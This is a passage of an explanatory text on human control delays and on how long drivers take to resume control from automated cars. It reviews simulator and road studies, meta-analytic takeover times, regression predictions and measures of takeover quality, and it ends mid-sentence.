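The two views are hard to distinguish using the average measurements behind the crossover model. Suppose a person takes 0.15 seconds to respond but checks the error only every 0.2 seconds. The information they act on is then between 0.15 and 0.35 seconds old, with an average of 0.25 seconds. At low frequencies, their steering would look much like that of a continuous controller with a 0.25-second delay.

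More detailed data can help distinguish continuous control from checking at intervals. McRuer and Krendel use "remnant" for the part of the operator's movement that the model does not account for. If a person checked the error at perfectly regular intervals, the remnant would be concentrated at a few frequencies that depend on the interval. Ordinary noise would spread it over all frequencies, but so would checking at irregular intervals, so a spread-out remnant rules out only checking at perfectly regular intervals.

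Two sudden disturbances in quick succession better distinguish continuous from intermittent control. A continuous controller would respond to both after the same delay, but an intermittent controller would take longer to respond to the second if it came during the first correction. If control is intermittent, the timing of a disturbance could matter as much as its size, because the response would be slowest when the disturbance arrived just after a correction had begun.

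### Preview and practice

Real drivers do better than the person watching a marker because they can see where the road goes. At 30 m/s, a car covers 7.5 metres in 0.25 seconds. A driver who looks further ahead than that can start turning the wheel early enough to match the bend, and can also allow for the car's own lag. The road stays the same however the driver steers, so steering this way cannot set off the growing swings in the first example.

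One diagram in MIT OpenCourseWare's slides gives the driver three inputs: the curve ahead and the errors in the car's heading and lane position. The driver does most of the steering in advance, based on the curve, and then only has to correct the remaining errors. This works for bends but not for gusts, which the driver can't see coming. In fog, the driver sees much less of the road ahead and has to rely more on correcting errors after they appear.

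McRuer and Krendel report that training raises the crossover frequency and shortens the delay until both level off. Practice also teaches operators how the machine responds, so they can predict its behaviour more accurately. If a disturbance repeats, people can learn the pattern and move before they see the error. Experimenters therefore use random-looking signals to study compensatory tracking, so their results leave out much of a skilled driver's ability on a familiar road.

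### When the machine adds its own delay

The person's delay and the machine's delay add together, and the total sets the stability limit. Suppose a pilot with a delay of 0.25 seconds flies at a crossover frequency of 3.1 radians per second, which leaves a phase margin of 45 degrees. If the flight computer adds another 0.25 seconds, the total delay is 0.5 seconds and the stability limit falls to π/(2 × 0.5), which is also 3.1 radians per second. The pilot then has no margin left, and the aircraft begins to swing up and down about once every two seconds. To regain the 45 degrees, the pilot would have to correct half as strongly.

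Engineers call such swings pilot-induced oscillation, although the aircraft contributes as much as the pilot. Tohidi and Yildiz describe it as an abnormal coupling between the two, and note that people tend to control more forcefully in tasks that demand close attention. A pilot who sees the nose swinging near the runway may therefore correct harder, which reduces the margin further. Holding the stick still would let the swings die out if the aircraft is stable by itself, but a pilot close to the ground may not feel able to do that.

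In *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues study a flight controller that adjusts itself to make an aircraft behave like a chosen reference model. They show mathematically that the pilot's delay can make the combination of pilot and controller unstable, even though the controller's own errors stay within bounds. Some combinations are stable for any delay, while others are stable only if the delay is short enough. A designer therefore has to test the controller together with a realistic model of the pilot.

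### An operator who is already engaged

The operators in these measurements were about as ready as an operator can be. They had practised until their performance was steady, and they were already holding the stick when the measurements began. McRuer and Krendel describe them as highly motivated, well trained and fully attentive, and say that the results represent the best performance to expect from pilots. The crossover model describes these operators well only near the crossover frequency, and sudden changes require a different model.

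The optimal control model can represent an operator who is paying only partial attention, for instance by adding noise to what they see. MIT OpenCourseWare lists this as an advantage, but warns that the model has several parameters that researchers must adjust to fit the data. A good fit to past performance therefore does not guarantee a good prediction for a new task. The model also assumes that the operator knows accurately how the machine responds.

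A driver who was reading a magazine a few seconds ago may not know how fast the car is going, where it is in the lane or how sharply it will turn. They might steer too strongly until they have readjusted to the car, and a delay of 0.25 seconds describes their steering only after that.

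## How long do drivers take to resume control from an automated car?

Across experiments, drivers take an average of just under three seconds to resume control from an automated car. Individual drivers have taken from less than one to more than 25 seconds, and some never responded. Much of this variation depends on what the driver was doing, how they received the takeover request and how much time they had.

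### What researchers measure

*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* describes a fairly typical experiment from 2025. The participant does a non-driving task in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself at 90 km/h in the middle lane of a straight three-lane highway. There are roadworks ahead, and the car issues a takeover request with a time budget of four or eight seconds, which is 100 or 200 metres at that speed. The participant must take over and merge into the right-hand lane, where seven cars are travelling at 80 km/h about 80 metres apart. Trials last three to five minutes, so participants can't tell when the request will come.

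Zhang and colleagues list several events that researchers can time in turn after a takeover request: the driver's gaze first responds, their eyes reach the road, their hands reach the wheel, and they make their first deliberate control input.

Drivers who are slow to look at the road or reach for the wheel are not always slow to take over. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe an experiment in which people playing Tetris on a mounted tablet looked at the road about two seconds later than people listening to an audiobook. The two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation. In another experiment, people texting on a hand-held tablet took 1.78 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, while those using a mounted tablet took 1.33 seconds, but the difference in takeover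 time was not statistically significant.

Not all researchers use the thresholds of two degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. Zhang and colleagues found that some instead used a threshold for steering acceleration, and others counted any input. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), timing stopped when the driver pressed a "takeover" button. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), drivers could regain control with a pedal, the steering wheel or a button. A driver can press a button before deciding whether to brake or steer, so times measured this way may be shorter than times to the first steering or braking.

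### The average over 129 studies

The largest collection of takeover times is the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies date from 2000 to 2018, and all but 13 appeared in 2015 or later. In all of them, drivers with their hands and feet off the controls had to take over because of a request or a critical event. Zhang and colleagues left out experiments in which the request and the event came at different times. In one excluded experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so drivers could have been responding to either one.

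Most of the studies compared several conditions, such as reading and not reading, and reported a mean takeover time for each. The resulting 520 condition means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from people who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Ten studies reported only medians, which Zhang and colleagues multiplied by 1.123 to estimate the means, because a few slow responses usually pull the mean above the median.

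The 520 means have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the means differ from one condition to another. Drivers within a condition also differ. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the standard deviation between drivers ranged from 0.88 to 1.44 seconds, depending on the condition. If 1.2 seconds were typical of all 520 conditions, the standard deviation of individual takeover times would be √(1.45² + 1.2²), or about 1.9 seconds.

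The average takeover time is also not a safe minimum for everyone, since many drivers took longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, from 2025, gives an average of about 2.72 seconds and calls it the generally accepted minimum for taking over safely, but a driver who takes over within that time may still hit the obstacle.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

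Studies differ in many ways, so comparing their means is a poor way to find causes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where ideally only one thing changed. The table gives the average difference for each kind of comparison. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
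| Hand-held device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s* |
| Traffic, instead of an empty road | +0.49 s* |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s* |
| Takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* |

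A hand-held device adds over a second to takeover time, but a visual task adds less than a third of a second if the hands are free. Occupied hands therefore seem to delay drivers more than occupied eyes do. Zhang and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and understand the request.

If drivers are slower because their hands are occupied, the delay should be longer when they have to steer than when they have to brake. Some experiments reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues support this. When people had to steer, they took 2.8 seconds if they were reading on a hand-held tablet and 2.25 seconds if the tablet was mounted. When they had to brake, the times were 3.1 and 2.9 seconds. In another experiment, sorting shapes by hand inside a bag delayed drivers by about 0.7 seconds when they had to change lanes,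 but not when they had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle. Posture also matters. People who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for people facing forwards.

The type of signal matters because a driver who is looking at something else can miss a light. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which late detection of a purely visual request raised the 95th percentile of response times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Most drivers may still respond promptly to such a request, but a few respond very late. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 people in a simulator with a warning sound and an icon on the central console. Half reported never seeing the icon. Once drivers notice a request, extra information seems to save little time. Zhang and colleagues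 found no reduction in mean takeover time when signals also indicated where the hazard was, although such signals might help drivers choose a better response.

Age had no consistent effect, even between groups with average ages as far apart as 23 and 67. Mental effort had no clear effect either. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a demanding task can draw a driver's attention from the road but also keep them alert, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

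A later review of 51 studies agrees with some of these results. Takeover times were 65% shorter with a takeover request and 1.8% longer for each extra second of time budget. But they were also about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume and 37% longer when the request was urgent. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both traffic and urgency.

Their result on traffic is more convincing because it also holds within single experiments. In Körber and colleagues' experiment, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Comparisons across studies can easily reverse an effect of this size. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who had to decide between braking and steering appear faster (2.66 seconds) than drivers who only had to keep the car in its lane (3.43 seconds), probably because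 researchers usually set the harder decision in more urgent situations. The disagreement over urgency is harder to resolve, and the two reviews may have classified urgency differently.

### Predicting the mean for a particular situation

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 520 means, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It predicts the logarithm of the mean takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time by a fixed amount. In the baseline case, a Level 3 car gives an audible takeover request to a driver who is doing a visual task with their hands free. The situation is urgent, which usually means a time budget of eight seconds or less, and the driver does not have to consider other road users. The predicted mean takeover time for this case is 2.15 seconds.

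| Change from the baseline | Multiply by | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no risk of collision) | e^0.466 = 1.59 | 3.43 s |
| Medium urgency | e^0.247 = 1.28 | 2.75 s |
| Hand-held device | e^0.231 = 1.26 | 2.71 s |
| Request without sound | e^0.213 = 1.24 | 2.66 s |
| Other road users to consider | e^0.182 = 1.20 | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | e^−0.098 = 0.91 | 1.95 s |
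| Request with vibration as well as sound | e^−0.180 = 0.84 | 1.80 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | e^−0.285 = 0.75 | 1.62 s |

Suppose the driver is holding a phone and the car asks them to take over because the motorway section where it can drive itself is about to end. This changes two things from the baseline, the urgency and the hand-held device:

2.15 s × e^0.466 × e^0.231 ≈ 4.3 s

This prediction is the mean for a group of drivers, not the time any one driver will take. Even the mean is uncertain, because studies that match on all these factors still have different mean takeover times. The regression estimates the variance between studies as 0.136 on the logarithmic scale, which is a standard deviation of 0.37. One standard deviation either way multiplies the prediction by about 0.69 or 1.45, so about a third of similar studies would have means outside 3.0 to 6.2 seconds.

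The regression also assumes that the factors do not interact, so a hand-held device always multiplies the time by 1.26. This adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent case and 0.89 seconds in the non-urgent one, which fits the impression of Jarosch and colleagues that hand-held tasks delay drivers more when there is less urgency. But the regression would give the same delay for braking as for steering, which does not fit the experiment in which the delay disappeared when drivers had to stop.

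The driver in the lorry example has a six-second time budget and is holding a magazine, so the regression predicts a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds. A driver who took that long would stop about 24 metres short of the lorry. The four seconds assumed earlier is longer than average for this situation, though well within the normal range.

### Ability and motivation

The time budget is the hardest factor to interpret. Drivers who are given more time to take over usually take longer to do so. Liang and colleagues list experiments that gave drivers different budgets for the same kind of takeover. In one, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds when the budget rose from five to seven seconds. In another, budgets of 5, 8 and 10 seconds gave means of 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds. But two others, with budgets between four and eight seconds, found almost no difference or a slight fall.

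Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction Summala made for braking. Drivers' response times depend on both how quickly they can respond and how quickly they want to. If there is plenty of time, a driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. Motivation could also explain why age makes so little difference. Older drivers have slower simple reactions, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

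A measured takeover time is usually longer than the shortest time the driver could have managed. Someone who takes six seconds when nothing is urgent might have done it in three. A fast takeover can also be misleading, because a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds of a request may have skipped necessary checks, which affects how well they drive afterwards.

The budget can also change the mean takeover time even if each driver responds just as fast. Drivers who have not responded when the car reaches the obstacle have no takeover time, so the mean excludes them. Suppose six drivers would take 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 7 seconds. With a six-second budget, the experiment records only the first five, and the mean is 3 seconds. With a ten-second budget, it records all six, and the mean is 3.7 seconds. This could explain part of the apparent effect of longer budgets, though probably a small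 part if few drivers fail to respond.

Motivation affects takeover time most clearly when there is no deadline. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take over in a simulator when the car prompted them, with no hazard ahead and no time pressure. According to Jarosch and colleagues, the median takeover time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) reports that individual takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, at a simulated speed of 70 mph (113 km/h).

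The drivers who were monitoring had nothing in their hands and could watch the road, yet half of them took longer than 4.6 seconds to resume control. Attentive drivers usually brake for a surprise within about two seconds, so the monitoring drivers probably chose to take most of that time. The extra 1.5 seconds that drivers took when reading is easier to attribute to the task, because neither condition was urgent. But some of that delay could also have been by choice, if people finished their sentence before putting the page down.

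Eriksson and Stanton criticize researchers for concentrating on urgent handoffs, when planned ones, such as leaving a motorway, will be more common. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the full range of takeover times instead of the mean or median. He and Eriksson also warn against using data from critical situations to set how much notice drivers get for routine handoffs. Drivers given only the few seconds that people need in an emergency would have to take over just as urgently at every motorway exit.

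Whether takeover time reflects a driver's ability or their motivation also depends on what they know. A driver who can see the lorry will hurry. If the car sounds the same chime for a lorry as for a motorway exit, a driver who relies on the chime may take the wheel at a comfortable pace, even if they could respond in three seconds, and find they had less time than they thought.

### Slow responses and missing ones

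Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a collision depends on the slowest drivers, not the average one. Takeover times, like reaction times, typically have a long tail of slow responses.

The lorry example shows how much the slowest drivers matter. Suppose the takeover times of drivers reading a magazine follow a right-skewed lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. About a fifth of the drivers would take longer than 3.5 seconds, too long to stop before the lorry. Nearly 2% would take longer than six seconds and so would crash before touching the controls. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.3% of drivers beyond six seconds.

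Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time. Takeover times therefore tend to vary more in conditions where they are longer on average. The researchers warn that this is not enough to calculate crash risk or recommend a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases that small experiments rarely capture.

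Experiments also tend to test drivers who have had recent practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so most of them took over more than once. Drivers were about a second faster the second time. If someone's first takeover lasts 3.5 seconds and the next four last 2.5 seconds each, their average is 2.7 seconds. The first time may be a better guide to an emergency on the road, where a car owner may go months between urgent requests and no experimenter tells them that one is likely. The newer experiments also begin with practice. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers practised switching the automation on and off twice before the test began.

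There is little evidence on how long sleeping drivers take to resume control. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment with 24 people who had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before. They lay back in a reclining seat and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep while the car drove itself. The car then raised the seat and sounded a warning, and they had 30 seconds to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

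Drivers who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took longer to press the button than drivers who were already awake. Drivers who woke from deeper sleep also tended to take longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because people usually find it harder to function after waking from deep sleep, and this group did make more driving errors afterwards. The experiment had so few participants that it may have missed a real delay. Pressing a button on request is also much easier than working out how to get round a lorry. Tomzig and colleagues recommend that a car avoid waking people from deeper sleep, or give them enough time to recover before they drive.

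Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in the experiments sometimes failed to respond at all, and that the reported means leave these drivers out. If 95 out of 100 drivers take over after 2.7 seconds on average and the other five do nothing, the reported mean is still 2.7 seconds. A model of driver response based on that mean would be wrong about the five drivers who most needed help, unless it included a separate probability of no response.

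### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The type of simulator seems to make little difference. Takeover time averaged 2.67 seconds in desktop simulators, 2.84 in simulators with a car cabin or a wide field of view, and 2.57 in real cars and simulators that move, and simulator type had no significant effect in the regression. But drivers can't be hurt in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may therefore feel less at risk and respond more slowly than they would on the road. They think it safer to rely on the direction of an effect, such as the delay from a hand-held device, than on its exact size.

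California at first required companies testing automated cars on the road to report how long drivers took to resume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed reports from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues say the analysis covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. They contrast this with the 2.72 seconds found by Zhang and colleagues, and conclude that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

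The contrast has more to do with the drivers than with the cars. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the first of these reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. The companies chose test drivers from outside software engineering so that they would experience the car as an average driver might. But these drivers were rigorously trained, constantly alert and instructed to take control whenever they felt it necessary. California's rules also required them to monitor the car at all times. They were not reading a magazine when they had to take over, and they were employed because the car might fail.

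When the technology failed, Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds after the alert to take manual control, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds. Dixit and colleagues note that this is very close to the 0.82 seconds that drivers in an earlier study took to brake in a test car. On city streets, the most common time was about 0.37 seconds. This is hardly longer than a simple reaction in the laboratory, so many of the drivers probably already had their hands on or very near the wheel. These times are closer to the reaction times of attentive people than to the takeover times of people returning from another task.

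The Mercedes-Benz times have a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds, larger than their mean. Since a time cannot be negative, a few of these drivers must have taken much longer than the rest. Dixit and colleagues also found that times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust in the technology. If they are right, owners who have driven for months without a problem may respond more slowly than test drivers. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and in the first year some gave only an upper limit, such as "less than one second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use.

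A fairer comparison is with ordinary people on real roads who were doing something other than driving. Jarosch and colleagues describe such experiments using the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly does the work of the automation. In non-critical traffic, people took 3.5 seconds to switch off the system after playing Tetris on a mounted screen and 5.0 seconds after reading a hand-held magazine. These times are much longer than California's and similar to the regression's predictions for low urgency of 3.4 seconds with the hands free and 4.3 seconds with a hand-held device.

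These averages may be of little help to a driver who waits for the takeover request. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports 2025 tests of two production-style driving systems in real cars. The cars asked the driver to take over when they were already drifting out of the lane, on average 0.56 seconds before one car left it and 0.47 seconds before the other. None of the 520 condition means is that short, and a test driver who took California's average of 0.83 seconds would also have been too late to keep the car in its lane.

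## Is a driver who has taken the wheel back in control?

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first deliberate input, but the driver may make that input before understanding much of the traffic situation. Drivers usually get their hands to the wheel within about two seconds of a request, and this time varies little across traffic situations. Working out what the other vehicles are doing can take longer, and steering may take more than half a minute to become steady.

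The driver has to recover what psychologists call situation awareness, which means noticing the important things nearby, understanding them, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver has situation awareness of a car behind them if they see it in the mirror, realise that it is gaining on them, and expect it to be alongside in two seconds.

### Hands on the wheel

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, measured how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel separately from how long they took to decide to brake. In a simulator, 89 drivers wrote texts or searched the internet on a built-in screen while the car followed an SUV along a motorway. The SUV swerved round a broken-down vehicle, and the car requested a takeover and began to brake gently. If the driver did nothing, the car would hit the broken-down vehicle 4.9 to 6.6 seconds later. A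 line of cars had just filled the lane to the left, so the only safe response was to brake.

Zeeb and colleagues grouped the drivers by how they had divided their attention in the minute before the request. A driver's longest spell without looking at the road averaged 44 seconds in the "high-risk" group and 9 seconds in the "low-risk" group. The groups did not differ significantly in when they first looked at the road (after 0.69 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (after 1.14 seconds). But high-risk drivers braked after 2.31 seconds and low-risk drivers after 1.63 seconds, and 45% of the high-risk drivers crashed, compared with 15% of the low-risk drivers.

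All but two of the crashes were with cars in the left lane. Those drivers had their hands on the wheel in good time but steered into an occupied lane, so a delay in taking the wheel cannot explain the crashes. The high-risk drivers may have been worse drivers in other ways, since they chose how often to look up.

Zeeb and colleagues suggest that reaching for the wheel is almost a reflex, set off by the warning sound. In their 2016 experiment, drivers steered through a bend in a gust of wind after writing an email, reading the news, watching a video or having no task. The four groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel. But over the next ten seconds, those who had been reading or watching a video strayed 28 to 29 cm from the centre of the lane on average, compared with 20 cm for those with no task. The difference is small, and only 11 people had no task. The drivers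 also judged their own distraction poorly, rating the email as the most distracting task even though the email writers did not steer significantly worse than people with no task.

Drivers take longer to touch the wheel when they are holding something. In a third experiment, with 95 people, drivers holding a tablet touched the wheel after 2.19 seconds when they had to steer and 2.20 seconds when they had to brake. With the tablet in a mount, the times were 1.48 and 1.58 seconds. Whether they had to steer or brake made little difference.

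Drivers who had been holding a tablet also strayed further from the lane centre after taking over. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide reaches the line when it is 0.85 metres off centre. The maximum deviation averaged 0.83 metres for drivers with no task, which would just keep them inside such a lane, and 1.37 metres for those holding a tablet. About a third of the tablet holders put it down before doing anything else. They did not look at the road for two seconds, and they strayed furthest, with an average maximum of 1.83 metres.

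### When a faster response is a worse one

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave some drivers five seconds to take over and others seven. The drivers, all BMW employees, sat in a moving simulator and searched for symbols on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. They had been told the system was flawless and did not need watching. The takeover request came just as a vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a crash in their lane. Drivers could stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to look to know that.

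A separate group drove the same route manually and received no warning when the crash came into view. After exclusions, 15 drivers remained in the five-second group, 13 in the seven-second group, and 13 in the manual group.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
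| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers with five seconds had shorter takeover times, but Gold and colleagues found that these drivers checked their mirrors and blind spot less and braked more. Three of the 15 stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues think that undecided drivers brake to give themselves more time to decide what to do. This is often sensible, but a needless emergency stop endangers whoever is behind.

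Peak acceleration did not differ statistically significantly between the two time budgets, so the evidence that five seconds led to worse driving is mainly the missed checks and needless stops. Seven seconds may not have been enough either, since only a minority in each group looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane. If a car had been in the blind spot, several of these successful takeovers could have ended in crashes.

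Drivers in the automated group used the extra two seconds partly to respond later and partly to manoeuvre. After their first input, they had on average 2.9 seconds left with a five-second budget and 4.1 seconds left with a seven-second budget. Manual drivers given five seconds responded in about 1.2 seconds, leaving them 3.8 seconds. They had slightly less time to manoeuvre than the automated group with seven seconds, yet their peak acceleration was only about half as high. There were only five of these manual drivers, but the comparison suggests that two extra seconds do not make up for having missed the previous 15 minutes of traffic.

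A short takeover time can mean that a driver was alert or hurried. In the emergency that Zeeb and colleagues studied, the quicker drivers had kept an eye on the road, and they crashed less often. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment took over faster when they had less time, but they skipped checks.

### How long recovery takes

A driver who has avoided the obstacle may still not be driving normally. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied the minute of manual driving after each time a simulated car handed back control at about 70 mph (31 m/s). On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Thirty-seven drivers provided usable data.

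Drivers looked at the centre of the road for an average of 73% of the manual period after a regular handoff and 72% after one triggered by looking away. Measured in five-second steps over the minute, this share stayed fairly steady after a regular handoff. After a handoff triggered by looking away, it was low for the first five seconds, rose, jumped between 15 and 20 seconds, and then fell until about 40 to 45 seconds. These drivers looked at the road early on but took much longer to settle into a regular way of watching it.

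Drivers in both conditions also needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. From about ten seconds after the handoff, drivers kept a steadier course if the handoff had been regular.

Drivers were steering throughout the 40 seconds, and Merat and colleagues were measuring how steadily, so the result does not mean that drivers were helpless for that long. The study included no fully manual drive, so it is hard to tell how far the settled steering differed from ordinary driving. The result does show that drivers steer better after a handoff they expect, but still do not recover immediately.

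Looking at the road is only indirect evidence of situation awareness, because a driver can look at a car without working out where it is going. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 16 participants' awareness and driving after either 5 or 50 seconds' warning that the automation would end. They also made the comparison in five-second steps over the first minute. There was no hazard ahead, and participants could not take over early. On some drives they played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself.

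Drivers controlled their speed better and had more appropriate situation awareness after the 50-second warning, and also when they had not been playing the game. But drivers who had not been playing were worse at lane keeping in the first ten seconds. The eye movement patterns associated with basic control of the car did not change with the length of the warning or the game. Different parts of driving seem to recover separately, so good lane keeping is weak evidence that a driver understands the traffic. The study had 16 participants, so the details may not replicate.

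An earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson supports the same conclusion. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* reports that drivers responded to the handoff signal immediately but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness.

### How to judge a takeover

Researchers measure the quality of a takeover in many ways. Four measures come up often:

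| Measure | How to calculate it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value of the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed | Braking abruptly can improve it |
| Peak acceleration | The highest value of √(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ is acceleration along the road and a₂ is acceleration across it | A driver who does nothing gets a good score until the crash |
| Lane deviation | The distance from the centre of the lane, or how much that distance varies | It is hard to interpret when the driver should change lanes |
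| Crash rate | The share of drivers who hit something | Small experiments may have no crashes at all |

Peak acceleration matters because tyres have limited grip, which braking and steering share. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s² needs about 7 m/s² in total. On a wet road, that may be more than the tyres can provide.

The measures can also give conflicting ratings of the same takeover. Suppose the driver approaching the stopped lorry at 30 m/s starts braking after 2.7 seconds, 99 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², they stop 24 metres short, with a minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², they stop 43 metres short, with a minimum of 3.3 seconds. The harder stop rates better on minimum time to collision but worse on peak acceleration. It is also more likely to cause a crash from behind, a risk neither measure includes. Liang and colleagues describe a similar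 dispute, in which some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of quality and others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

Crash rate is the easiest measure to interpret, but estimating it takes many drivers. If one driver in ten would crash in some situation, there is still a one-in-four chance that none of 13 drivers will crash. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies that all reported takeover time. Only nine reported time to collision, and eight reported a crash rate. Researchers therefore know much more about how soon drivers act than about how well they act.

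Soares and colleagues also found lower crash rates in simpler experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task, so a low crash rate may be partly due to an easy test.

Pooling experiments helps with small samples, but not with measures that differ between studies. Weaver and DeLucia published a meta-analysis of takeover performance in 2022. Liang and colleagues cite it, along with two other reviews, as evidence that the time budget affects how soon and how well drivers take over.

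### Can drivers have too much warning?

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. If the budget is no longer than the takeover time, the driver has no time left to manoeuvre, which can be dangerous. Longer budgets improve outcomes up to a point. If the budget is far too long, outcomes get worse again, because drivers may take the early request for a false alarm, or find the handoff tedious and lose trust in the system. Early handoffs can also waste time and disturb traffic.

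The relation is qualitative, with no equation for the curve and no figure for where it peaks. The peak should differ between drivers, since a driver who needs five seconds to take over needs a longer time budget than one who needs two.

There is good evidence that drivers take over better when they have more time. Gold and colleagues' drivers made more checks with seven seconds than with five. In an experiment that Pampel and colleagues describe, drivers approaching a closed lane moved over in better time with eight seconds than with four. Researchers disagree about where the improvement ends. Zeeb and colleagues cite a study in which drivers with six to eight seconds did as well as manual drivers, but with seven seconds, Gold and colleagues still found much higher accelerations than in manual driving.

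There is much less evidence that takeovers get worse when the time budget is too long. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments and the time budget that researchers recommended after each. Two experiments tested only one budget. In six of the nine that compared several, the researchers recommended the longest they had tried, and in a seventh they recommended eight seconds or more after testing up to ten. An experiment in which the longest budget works best cannot show that a longer one would be worse.

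Only two of the 11 recommended a shorter budget than the longest they tested, without allowing for a longer one. One recommended five seconds after testing up to eight. In the other, Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged ten acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite this study for finding that very long budgets bring no significant further gain in safety, which means that safety levels off rather than declines. Wan and Wu also wanted takeovers to be efficient, so they had a reason to prefer ten seconds even if 60 were equally safe.

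Other evidence for the decline depends on what counts as a good outcome. One study judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h, though suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. The warning about false alarms is reasonable, but the researchers who raised it did not observe the problem, since their experiment compared only four and seven seconds. However, older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15, and Pampel and colleagues' drivers did better after 50 seconds than after 5. Two time budgets are too few to rule out a peak between them, and those drivers could not respond early or ignore the request.

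The evidence fits a pattern in which safety improves steeply as drivers get more time to take over, then levels off. Beyond that point, extra time may still worsen comfort, trust or traffic flow. Real drivers who get frequent early requests might learn to ignore them, which would also reduce safety, but a single simulator session is a poor way to test this.

Liang and colleagues also subtract the average takeover time from the recommended budget in ten of the studies, and get an average takeover buffer of six seconds. This figure partly reflects which budgets the researchers in those studies chose to test, since many of the recommendations were the longest budget tested. It is still more than twice the average takeover time in the same studies, 2.65 seconds, which suggests that much of the work of taking over remains after the driver's first input.

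### What to count in the time required

If drivers can get their hands ready while they are working out what is happening, the two times overlap and the longer one sets the delay. A simple estimate of the time required for an action is then:

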